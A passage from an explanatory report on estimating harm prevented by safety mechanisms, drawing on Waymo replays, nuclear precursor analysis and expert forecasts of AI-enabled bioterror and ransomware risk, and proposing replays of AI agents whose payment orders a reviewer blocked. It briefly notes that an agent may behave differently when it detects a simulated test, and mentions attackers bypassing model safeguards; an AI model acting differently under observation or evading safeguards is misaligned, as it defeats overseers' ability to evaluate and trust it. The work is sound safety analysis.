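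A company that counted every takeover as a prevented crash would have overstated the number at least a thousandfold. More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no contact in simulation, so the 29 simulated contacts imply more than 29,000 takeovers. Only a tiny fraction of the takeovers had anything to do with safety. The log of an AI agent's reviewer may contain a much higher share of dangerous events, but nobody can tell from the number of blocks alone.

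Even a correct count of contacts is a poor measure of harm, since more than half of the simulated ones were too mild to hurt anyone. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist bumped at low speed into a car that had already stopped. Schwall and colleagues also warn that 6.1 million miles is too few to draw conclusions about how often severe injuries occur. Their replays therefore provide good evidence about small harms but almost no evidence about deaths, and preventing deaths may be the main reason for having an operator.

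### One response or many

Each of Waymo's replays ended in contact or no contact, so q was always 1 or 0. The simulated road users always responded the same way to the same situation. Real drivers differ in how fast they react and whether they are looking at the road, and these differences can determine whether they crash. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some takeovers with no simulated contact might have ended in a collision if the other driver had been distracted. They chose a single response for simplicity and transparency, and suggest improving the method by assigning probabilities to a range of responses.

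The two errors need not cancel out. Many more events are given a q of 0 than a q of 1, so rounding small probabilities down to zero can leave out much of the harm. Suppose each of the 29 simulated contacts really had an 80 per cent chance of happening. The expected number of contacts then falls from 29 to about 23. But if 1,000 of the other takeovers were close calls, each with a 2 per cent chance of contact, they add 20, and the total rises to about 43.

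Some replays also depend on a judgement about how one person would have acted. In the only simulated head-on collision, a car came towards the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane late at night. The simulated Waymo vehicle braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. The engineers assumed that the other driver would not swerve, because the driving suggested somebody badly impaired or exhausted. If that driver would have swerved in time, the operator did not prevent a collision.

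The 57 per cent figure applies to Waymo's own operators and its 2019 software. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and monitored them for drowsiness. Their only task was to watch the road and the car. An ordinary owner supervising a self-driving car would probably prevent a smaller share of contacts.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

An analyst can break the path to a nuclear accident into steps and ask which of them had not yet happened. This is more feasible than replaying the whole accident, including every person's response, the way Waymo replays a few seconds of driving, which nobody can do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used this method since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, set up shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The harm it tries to estimate is damage to the reactor core.

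The analysts use an event tree, a diagram that begins with a fault such as the loss of power from the grid. At each safeguard the tree splits into one branch where the safeguard works and another where it fails. Each branch has a probability, and each path through the tree ends with the core either safe or damaged. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) explains that the programme first took these probabilities from records of how often equipment had failed when plants tested or needed it. The analysts also included the chance that operators would fix a failure while the accident was developing.

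When something goes wrong at a nuclear plant, the analyst assigns a probability of 1 to the failures that occurred. The other safeguards keep their usual chance of failing, even if they worked. Adding up the probabilities of the paths that end in core damage gives the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that an event like this one would damage the core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out a separate calculation for equipment found broken when no accident had begun. The analyst estimates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

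Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's grid power and the first of its two backup generators fails to start. The second one starts, and the core is never in danger. If the second generator fails on 5 per cent of attempts, and operators would be unable to restore power in time in 10 per cent of cases, the probability of core damage is

1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

or one in 200. The answer would be higher if whatever stopped the first generator could also have stopped the second. With a 30 per cent chance of failure for the second generator, it would be 0.03. Such common causes matter enough that the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook based on more than 900 precursors since 1969, gives them a chapter of their own.

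The one in 200 measures how close the plant came to an accident, not what the second generator prevented. To estimate that, the analyst has to remove the second generator from the tree. Core damage would then have depended only on whether the operators restored power in time, so q is 0.1, or 20 times as high. Anyone who applies the nuclear method to a blocked AI action has to make the same choice. The analyst keeps the reviewer in the tree, with the usual chance of missing a bad order, to estimate how close the firm came to a loss, and removes the reviewer to estimate what the reviewer prevented.

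The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least one in a million. At one in 1,000 it becomes a "significant precursor", which the NRC includes in its reports to Congress. The threshold for a precursor can be higher for events that shut a reactor down, because the NRC excludes any that pose less risk than a lasting loss of normal cooling at the same plant. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024, which the fire brigade took 41 minutes to put out. The reactor shut down automatically, and half of its safety equipment had to run on an emergency generator. The NRC estimated the probability of core damage at 6 in a million, below the plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so it did not count the fire as a precursor.

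A nuclear plant can have an alarming list of faults and still have a low probability of core damage. The latest significant precursor in the NRC's 2024 list dates from 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. It had cracked nozzles, a damaged reactor vessel head and an emergency cooling system that debris might have clogged. The NRC estimated that these faults together raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000. Someone who read only the list of faults would probably have guessed a much higher number. Some earlier events came closer to an accident. In 1985 the same plant lost the water supply that normally cools the reactor, and an operator's mistake cut off the emergency supply as well. The NRC put the probability of core damage that time at 1 in 100.

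In 2024, American nuclear plants filed 165 event reports. Screening removed 141, and analysts found that nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. The NRC added a tenth from an inspection finding for which the plant had filed no report. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. A regulator that tracked only the number of near misses could therefore see it fall in a year when the risk rose.

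The programme depends on unusually good records. Sattison says that plants must by law report safety failures in a standard format, that the NRC permanently stations inspectors at every plant, and that the penalties for not reporting are severe. He calls compliance "virtually absolute". Even so, for 1990 the programme analysed 28 precursors and listed 53 potentially significant events that it did not analyse, because analysis was impractical or there was too little information.

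Comparisons over time are also difficult. The programme estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979, and 0.16 for 1980 and 1981. Sattison attributes lower risk in the later period to more reliable systems and added protection. But he warns against inferring overall trends from the programme's reports, because its models and its rules for selecting events have changed so often. Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy (1996) reviewed the programme in *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis* and found it useful, but called for more care in interpreting its results.

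### Small changes for the worse

To build an event tree, an analyst needs to know what the safeguards are and how often each one fails. Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, proposes a looser method that also covers terrorism, wildfires and volcanoes. For each past event, the analyst asks what change in circumstances could have turned it into a disaster, and how likely that change was. The analyst then lists the alternative losses in a table with their probabilities.

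One of Woo's examples is a plot to crash a hijacked airliner into the Eiffel Tower in December 1994. French intelligence learned of the plan from an informant, and commandos stormed the plane. Woo estimates that there was at least a 10 per cent chance that the informant would have failed. Because the tower was unharmed, aviation authorities did not change their policy on hijackings. Woo thinks that if it had been harmed, they might have done so years before the attacks of September 2001.

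The same kind of table would work for the $40,000 payment order to an altered bank account, with these invented probabilities:

| Without the reviewer | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm loses nothing | 0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| The firm pays and recovers a quarter | 0.60 | $30,000 | $18,000 |
| The firm pays and recovers nothing | 0.25 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| The thief succeeds and comes back for more | 0.05 | $300,000 | $15,000 |
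| Total | 1.00 | | $43,000 |

The simpler estimate for this order, with a q of 0.9 and a single loss of $30,000, was $27,000. More than a third of the new total comes from the thief's return, which has a probability of only 5 per cent. The firm probably has less evidence for this row than for any other. Woo's 10 per cent for the informant has the same weakness, because it is a judgement rather than a count of how often informants fail.

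Woo considers only changes that would have made things worse. This suits his purpose of finding dangers that insurers have overlooked, but it would bias an estimate of the average loss upward. He describes a 1991 wildfire in the hills east of San Francisco Bay that destroyed more than 3,800 homes. He writes that there was a chance of a few per cent that the hot wind would have lasted another half-day and driven insured losses far above the actual $2.7 billion. However, firefighters were bringing the original fire under control by nightfall on the first day, and the disaster followed a new ignition the next morning. Without that ignition, the losses might have been a small fraction of $2.7 billion. An estimate of the expected loss has to include both possibilities.

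### Hindsight

Anyone who estimates q after the event knows how it ended, and this can push the estimate up or down. Woo observes that people who come through an event with little damage tend to become complacent, and that accounts of disasters make the disasters look inevitable. A near miss may then seem never to have been dangerous. A security team that has just stopped a dramatic attack may err the other way and be certain that the attack would have succeeded.

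In 1976, the authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe evacuated many people from around a volcano. The major eruption they feared never came, and critics long called the evacuation unnecessary. Woo cites a later study that estimated how likely the eruption had been and found that the danger justified the evacuation.

An analyst estimating the harm prevented should use everything learned since the decision, even though the decision itself should be judged only on what people could have known at the time. Using later evidence for some cases but not others makes the estimate wrong. Suppose a reviewer blocks ten payment orders, each of which appears to have a 60 per cent chance of being fraudulent. Later enquiries show that six were fraudulent and four were genuine. If every fraud would have succeeded, the reviewer prevented six. An analyst who raises q to 1 for the confirmed frauds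 but leaves it at 0.6 for the genuine orders gets 6 + 2.4 = 8.4, which is 40 per cent too high. People easily make this mistake because they remember to update the cases that proved them right.

Fixed procedures help. Waymo analysed every takeover, and the NRC screens event reports against written criteria, so neither relies on staff to pick out memorable cases. The NRC's analysts also start from a plant model built before the event. They may change the model to fit what happened, which could reintroduce hindsight bias, but a second analyst reviews every evaluation and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on any precursor. Before anyone looks at the quarter's blocked orders, a firm with an AI agent could similarly write down how often its bank stops fraudulent payments.

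### One loss treated as an average

Working backwards from a single disaster is a much weaker method. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* does this for Knight Capital, the trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release reactivated old code. The paper's estimate that better oversight would have cut the loss by 83 per cent uses a 0.98 probability of failure. It derives this figure by setting the firm's loss equal to the probability of failure, P(F), times a 0.9 chance that a failure leads to harm, times a severity of $500 million:

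$440 million = P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

This gives a P(F) of about 0.98, which the paper interprets as near-certain failure each time the firm released software. But the left-hand side of the equation should be the average loss over all such releases, including those that went well, and the paper uses the loss from one that went badly. The same reasoning would imply that any house that burned to the ground had been certain to catch fire. To estimate P(F), an investigator would need to know how many similar releases Knight Capital had made. If there had been 500 and only this one had failed, the estimate would be 0.002.

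The other two inputs are also doubtful. The formula calls for the average severity of a harmful failure, but the $500 million is an estimate of the firm's maximum exposure. Using $440 million, the only severity observed, would give a P(F) of 1.11, which is impossible for a probability. Using $1 billion would give 0.49. The 0.9 is the paper's score, from 0 to 1, for how automated the trading system was, but the paper uses it as a probability. In its example of a bank that automates credit decisions, the same score is paired with a 0.85 chance of harm. Substituting 0.85 in the Knight Capital equation gives a P(F) of 1.04, which is also impossible.

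The 83 per cent doesn't depend on any of this, because P(F) and the severity cancel out:

(0.98 × 0.15 × $500 million) / (0.98 × 0.9 × $500 million) = 0.15 / 0.9 = 1/6

The loss with oversight is one-sixth of the loss without it, a reduction of 83 per cent. A firm that had lost $4 million, or one whose software failed once in 1,000 releases, would get the same percentage, because it depends only on the assumption that oversight would have lowered the chance of harm from 0.9 to 0.15. The paper's estimate that better testing would have reduced the loss by 90 per cent likewise follows from an assumed fall in P(F) from 0.98 to 0.1. The paper calls the case illustrative and leaves empirical testing to future work, but someone who sees the 83 per cent in a slide or summary could easily mistake it for a finding.

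The details of the incident would support a better estimate. The oversight that the paper imagines includes a switch that halts trading within five minutes. If Knight Capital's losses built up evenly over the 45 minutes, the first five cost about $49 million. If the switch would have worked nine times out of ten, the expected loss is

0.9 × $49 million + 0.1 × $440 million = $88 million

which is 80 per cent below the actual loss. This is close to the paper's result, but an investigator could check the inputs. The trading records would show how fast the losses grew, and tests of similar switches would show how often they work.

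### Replaying an AI agent

An AI agent is software, so engineers can in principle restart it from the moment before it was blocked, as Waymo did with its cars. Each step of Waymo's method has a counterpart for an agent that pays suppliers.

| Step | Self-driving car | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the starting point | Position, speed and sensor readings | Instructions, messages, files and the results of every action so far |
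| Run the same software | The version in the car that day | The same model, settings and tools |
| Simulate the surroundings | The road and the recorded traffic | Working copies of the email, purchasing and banking systems, with the data they held that day |
| Model other people | Braking and swerving | The supplier's replies, the bank's fraud check and the thief's next move |
| Test for harm | Contact, speed and angle | Money in the wrong account that the firm could not recover |

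Restoring the agent mostly requires good records. The log has to include what the agent read as well as what it did, because a web page or shared file may have changed since. A firm that uses a developer's hosted model also needs the developer to keep the old version available. *Quantifying Automation Risk* recommends logging failures that somebody catches before they take effect, which would show how often the agent fails as well as how often it does harm. It notes that aviation has well-established confidential reporting of near misses, while practice in healthcare AI and content moderation is less standardised. It also recommends recording how much freedom a system had when it failed, which most classifications of AI incidents omit.

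An agent built on a language model may act differently each time it runs from the same starting point, so engineers need to replay the event many times to estimate a probability. Suppose they restart the agent 200 times from just before the blocked order, with the reviewer removed. In 30 runs the agent notices the mismatched account later in the day and cancels the payment. In the other 170 the payment goes to the bank, whose fraud check stops 40 per cent of them. That leaves 102 successful thefts out of 200, so q is 0.51. With 200 runs, the random error is about seven percentage points either way. The assumption about the bank matters far more, since a fraud check that stopped 80 per cent would reduce q to 0.17.

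Waymo had to simulate only a few seconds, whereas an agent's task may last hours and involve several people. If the simulated supplier answers an email differently from how the real one would have, the agent may then act differently too, and the replay becomes less informative with every exchange. Stopping the replay right after the blocked action would avoid this but could miss most of the harm. As *Quantifying Automation Risk* points out, an agent's failures can compound over several actions before anyone detects them. For example, the agent might save the thief's account number as the supplier's and use it to pay every later invoice.

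An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that it is in a copy of the firm's systems. Engineers can test for this, and for other faults in the simulation, by replaying orders that the reviewer approved, since the firm knows how those turned out. If the replayed agent paid the right supplier in 99 per cent of cases and the real one did so in 90 per cent, the replays would underestimate the danger. The check is imperfect because approved orders are probably easier cases than blocked ones, but it takes little extra work once the test environment exists.

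Replay is much less useful when a person would have caused the harm. If a chatbot's filter blocks a request for help with a fraud, engineers can turn off the filter in a test environment and see what answer the model would have given. But they cannot replay what the user would have done next. The user might have spent weeks acting on the answer or lost interest that evening. For these events, the analyst has to list the steps between the answer and the harm, as the NRC does for a reactor, and estimate the probability of each with far fewer records than the NRC has.

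## Forecasting risk with and without a mechanism

A deterred attacker leaves no stopped event to replay, and old loss records don't help when the feared harm, such as an epidemic started with the help of AI, has never happened. In these cases, analysts ask people to forecast the probability of the harm without the mechanism and with it. These probabilities are p<sub>0</sub> and p<sub>1</sub> in the whole-risk formula, p<sub>0</sub> × C<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> × C<sub>1</sub>.

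### The 2025 biosecurity survey

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. All participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, first assuming that large language models (LLMs) had reached certain capabilities, and then assuming that certain safeguards were also in place.

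| Assumption | Yearly risk, median expert |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The model safeguards were protections against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse) and a requirement that the most capable models stay proprietary, so that nobody could download them. The screening measure legally required companies that make synthetic DNA to check both customers and orders.

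With both measures in place, the median falls by 0.85 percentage points. Each epidemic in question kills at least 100,000 people, so the number of expected deaths prevented each year is at least

0.0085 × 100,000 = 850

This is a minimum as long as the measures only prevent epidemics and don't make the remaining ones worse. The actual figure could be far higher. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill about 2.5 million people. Using that number, the same calculation gives about 21,000 deaths a year. Both figures are long-run averages, because at these probabilities the measures would prevent one epidemic roughly every 118 years.

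The figure of 850 also applies only if AI has given half of non-experts this ability. If the chance of that were 20 per cent, and the measures prevented nothing otherwise, the figure would be 170.

Such conditions can come true sooner than forecasters expect. Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implies that the median expert should then have raised the 0.3 per cent estimate to 1.5 per cent, but people may not revise their beliefs that way. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 77 forecasters. Their median estimate for a similar event was still 0.3 per cent, with the middle half of answers between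 0.005 and 1 per cent. It fell to 0.2 per cent after they learned that LLMs had not significantly helped novices in a laboratory trial. The two surveys had different mixes of participants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Problems with the subtraction

The median expert without the measures and the median expert with them may be different people, so the difference between the two medians need not be the reduction that a typical expert expects. Three invented experts can reproduce the survey's medians:

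| Expert | Without the measures | With the measures | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40% | 0.30% | 0.10 |
| B | 1.25% | 1.15% | 0.10 |
| C | 5.00% | 0.40% | 4.60 |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.40% | 0.10 |

Two of the three experts think the measures do very little, and the median reduction would prevent 100 expected deaths a year instead of 850. The mean reduction is 1.6 points, which would prevent 1,600 expected deaths a year. An analyst can avoid the problem by calculating each expert's reduction, then reporting the spread of those reductions.

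The 0.4 per cent forecast is also for both measures together. An AI developer can't credit its own safeguards with preventing all 850 deaths, because that figure includes the effect of screening by DNA companies. Dividing the credit would require a forecast for each measure alone.

A more basic difficulty is that learning that a government has adopted a policy can change a forecast for reasons unrelated to the policy's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during COVID-19. A forecaster who believes that mandates save lives may still predict more deaths if there is a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when the epidemic is bad.

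The same could happen with DNA screening. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or calm, and screening halves the risk either way.

| | Dangerous world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without screening | 2% | 0.2% |
| Risk with screening | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that governments adopt screening | 90% | 10% |

If governments adopt screening, there is a 90 per cent chance that the world is dangerous, and the risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.91%. If they do not, the chance is 10 per cent, and the risk is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.38%. An analyst who compared the two forecasts would conclude that screening more than doubles the risk, but imposing screening regardless of the danger would cut the risk from 1.1 to 0.55 per cent. The same error can also make a policy look better than it is, for example if the governments that adopt screening also respond best to outbreaks.

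Karger and colleagues recommend asking forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and that everything else stays the same at first. They also warn that an ordinary baseline forecast includes some chance that the policy will be adopted anyway. Suppose the experts who gave a baseline of 1.25 per cent in the biosecurity survey were allowing for a 50 per cent chance that both measures would already be in place. Then 1.25 is the average of 0.4 per cent, their forecast with the measures, and their forecast without them, which must be 2.1 per cent. The measures would reduce the risk by 1.7 percentage points, twice the published difference. Asking separately about a world in which nobody adopts the measures would remove the ambiguity.

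### Splitting a scenario into steps

If an expert gives only a forecast of 0.4 per cent, a critic who distrusts it can't tell which assumptions to dispute. Analysts can make the assumptions visible by splitting the path to harm into steps, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying the estimates, once without the mechanism and once with it. Event trees in nuclear risk analysis work similarly but start from a fault that has already occurred. For AI incidents, analysts must also estimate how often people try to cause the harm.

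In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often somebody starts an attack by the probability that every step succeeds and by the harm that results. Their research organisation, SaferAI, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. It takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' aims, and includes a step only if failing at it would end the attack.

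An analyst could use the same structure to value a safeguard that stops an AI model from helping criminals with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. With invented numbers:

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 15 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chance of running the software there | 0.6 | 0.6 |
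| Chance of spreading to other machines | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance of locking the files | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Loss per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $28.8 million | $11.5 million |

The safeguard is worth about $17.3 million a year. It reduces each of three factors by 20 to 33 per cent, and because the factors multiply, the loss falls by 60 per cent. If we overestimated the safeguard's effect on each step, the errors would compound in the same way.

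SaferAI's published models estimate how much risk AI adds. They compare attackers who get no useful help from AI with attackers who have full access to a model's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they use an open-weight model. The difference in risk is the most that a safeguard on AI could remove. To estimate a real safeguard's effect, an analyst would need a third run in which attackers get only the help that the safeguard lets through.

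The evidence for each step is expert estimates of how much an AI system of a given ability would help. Murray and colleagues define ability by the hardest task the system can complete on either Cybench, a set of hacking-competition exercises, or BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Neither test measures skill at deceiving people, although phishing is one of the nine scenarios. In seven of the nine, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

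Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues relied on an LLM playing five fictional experts. On the shared scenario, the LLM's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the LLM's. If the LLM's estimates for the other eight scenarios are also lower than human experts' would be, and the humans are right, those estimates are too low.

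Righetti's model of bioterrorism has six factors: the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share who could make a virus, the share of those who would succeed outside ideal conditions, the share who would try, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths. It covers only lone attackers and very small groups. Righetti supposes that AI enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers with planning. Under these assumptions, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, because most of the added people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

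Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 per cent interval for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000. These estimates assume no new safeguards. If stricter screening halved the share of capable attackers who succeed outside ideal conditions, and changed nothing else, it would prevent about 7,000 of the 14,000 expected deaths.

Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers, which gave medians of 2,000 and 8,000 deaths. These results are of the same order of magnitude as the biosecurity survey's, but the agreement is weak confirmation because Righetti co-authored the survey and used its answers as evidence for the model. The two studies also define the epidemic and the AI capability differently.

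### Dependence between steps

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each one is the probability for attackers who have passed all the earlier steps. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 0.9 chance of passing each of four steps, while the others have a 0.3 chance. The average chance across all attackers is 0.6 per step, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.13. The true chance that a random attacker succeeds is (0.9<sup>4</sup> + 0.3<sup>4</sup>) / 2 = 0.33, because the attackers who pass the first step are mostly the skilled ones. Touzet and colleagues note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook this kind of dependence.

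Murray and colleagues ask experts for the probability of each step given success at the previous one. The product of these probabilities is exact if nobody can succeed at a step without passing every earlier step. But an expert who takes the question literally, and considers everyone capable of the previous step, would still get the wrong answer. In the example, that expert would give 0.6 for the first step and 0.75 for each of the others, for a product of 0.25. It is safer to state in every question that all the earlier steps have succeeded.

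Attackers may also have more than one way past a step. If there are two independent routes and each works half the time, the chance that at least one works is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A safeguard that reduces one route's chance from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the combined chance to 0.55. An analyst who modelled only the guarded route would report a reduction of 80 per cent, when the actual reduction is 27 per cent.

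The number of attacks and the loss from each can also affect each other. When a type of attack becomes more profitable, more criminals attempt it, and victims who lose more money spend more on defence. Models that use an AI system's test scores to estimate each factor separately leave out these reactions. Experts who forecast the total loss directly can take them into account, although nobody can check whether they did. Analysts who have the resources should use both methods and treat a large gap between the results as a sign that either the model or the experts have missed something.

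### Bands instead of probabilities

Probabilities for individual steps may be more precise than anyone's knowledge of AI allows. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can calculate how often a power grid fails from the failure rates of its parts, but can't divide a modern AI system into parts this way. They therefore ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

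Bands are a sensible way to rank risks but a poor way to estimate how much a mechanism reduces them. Suppose one band runs from 0.1 to 1 per cent and the next from 1 to 10 per cent. A mechanism that cuts a risk from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent removes two-thirds of it but leaves it in the same band. Another that cuts a risk from 1.1 to 0.9 per cent moves it down a band, although it removes less than a fifth of the risk.

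### Writing scenarios and pricing them

All these methods leave out harms that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose that one group of people write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, to move events from the third category to the second. A separate group of insurance underwriters, who normally decide what to charge for covering a risk, would then estimate each story's probability and cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the cycle would repeat.

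Carpenter and colleagues model this on an exercise under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Insurers receive a description of a hypothetical attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The description includes the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and each insurer estimates only what it would have to pay. Carpenter and colleagues would have underwriters estimate probabilities as well, which is much harder. A scenario this specific will almost certainly never happen exactly as written, so the underwriters need to price the whole class of events it represents.

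Carpenter and colleagues argue for keeping the writers and the underwriters independent. People who have spent weeks making a disaster plausible are probably not the best judges of how likely it is, and writers who expect a sceptical underwriter may leave out their stranger ideas. Separating the two roles can therefore correct exaggerated fears and reveal dangers that analysts had missed.

To estimate prevented harm, the underwriters would price each story twice, with and without the mechanism. The stories should describe what the mechanism does at each point and how it might fail or make things worse. The sum of the price differences would still omit the mechanism's effect on dangers that no writer has imagined. The proposal relies on a mathematical model with assumptions about the cost and quality of the stories, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the proposal cannot remove the deepest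 uncertainty.

### Asking experts

Analysts depend on experts' judgement whether they forecast a total or a single step. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) attributes this to the lack of historical precedent, and notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses experts' estimates for the risks of nuclear plants. How analysts ask the questions can greatly change the experts' answers.

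Asking experts for a low and a high figure before a best guess is better, because those who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it and give too narrow a range. For each factor, Murray and colleagues collected the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay within the range. If an expert gives a range of 10 to 30 per cent, the analyst can fit a wider distribution when the expert is 60 per cent confident in it than when the expert is 90 per cent confident.

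A best guess is often the value that the expert considers most likely, which can be well below the average. For quantities such as losses, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the smallest and largest possible values and m is the most likely one. If a ransomware attack most likely costs $200,000 but could cost anything from $100,000 to $1.2 million, the mean is $350,000. An analyst who multiplied best guesses would understate the loss by more than 40 per cent.

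The nine experts in the ransomware study first answered alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered alone again. The discussion lets people correct misunderstandings, and the private second round reduces the pressure to agree. Some odd answers remained. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third of its level without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the no-AI figure. Another gave the same estimate for AI systems of every ability. The work is also demanding, since this one scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each person. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts to find nine who would take part, and those nine may not be typical.

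To combine the experts' answers, Murray and colleagues had a computer repeatedly pick an expert at random, draw a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiply the values. Drawing all the values from one person preserves any link between that person's estimates, such as a belief that both the number of attackers and their success rate will be high. It also preserves disagreement between experts, which averaging their estimates before multiplying would hide. However, a few high estimates can dominate the average of the results. In the human experts' combined distribution for total risk, the mean was higher than three-quarters of the values.

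### Scoring questions that never resolve

Forecasters normally have a reason to be careful, because somebody will compare their answers with what happened. Nobody can make that comparison for the difference between a forecast of the risk with a mechanism and a forecast without it. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring as a substitute. An organiser divides good forecasters into two teams that do not communicate, and pays each person according to how close their answer is to the other team's median.

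The payment encourages honest work only if forecasters expect honest work from the other team. Suppose three people each receive a prize if they all name the same number of deaths from future pandemics. They could all say zero without doing any research, and none of them would gain by changing their answer. But if they know one of them always researches the question properly, and expect proper research to lead everyone to about the same answer, the others can win only by researching it too. This is why Karger and colleagues want forecasters with strong records.

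The researchers tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for a date about four weeks away. They promised the first group prizes for forecasts close to the truth. They promised the second group prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A control group had no reward for accuracy. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the control group. On another measure, which covered people's whole range of estimates, the first group did slightly better than the second.

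This is good evidence that people work about as hard to match a good panel's forecasts as to match the truth. However, the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. When a question never resolves, both teams can only predict each other, and the experiment did not test that arrangement.

A second study did use two such teams, each of about a dozen experienced forecasters. In August 2020, each team estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately imposed each of 11 policies or either of two combinations of them. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They estimated that the most effective option, a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, would save more than 40,000 lives. The stay-at-home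 order ranked first among the single policies, although several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the version in their question was stricter than most American orders.

The teams may agree partly because they use the same epidemic models and news reports, and any error in those would move both medians together. The forecasters' combined median for deaths in 2020 without a new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. A forecaster who knows something that the other team doesn't may even lose money by using it. Karger and colleagues suggest making the teams large to address this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 per cent. Large teams don't help with an insight that most people would reject. In an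 anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, with an average difference of about 15 per cent.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about threats to humanity, including how much a given measure would reduce them. An organiser who used it for AI safeguards could add questions whose answers will become known, such as whether an independent team will get past a model's protections within three months. The organiser would then give forecasters who did badly on those questions less weight on the ones nobody can check.

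## Putting values on the harm avoided

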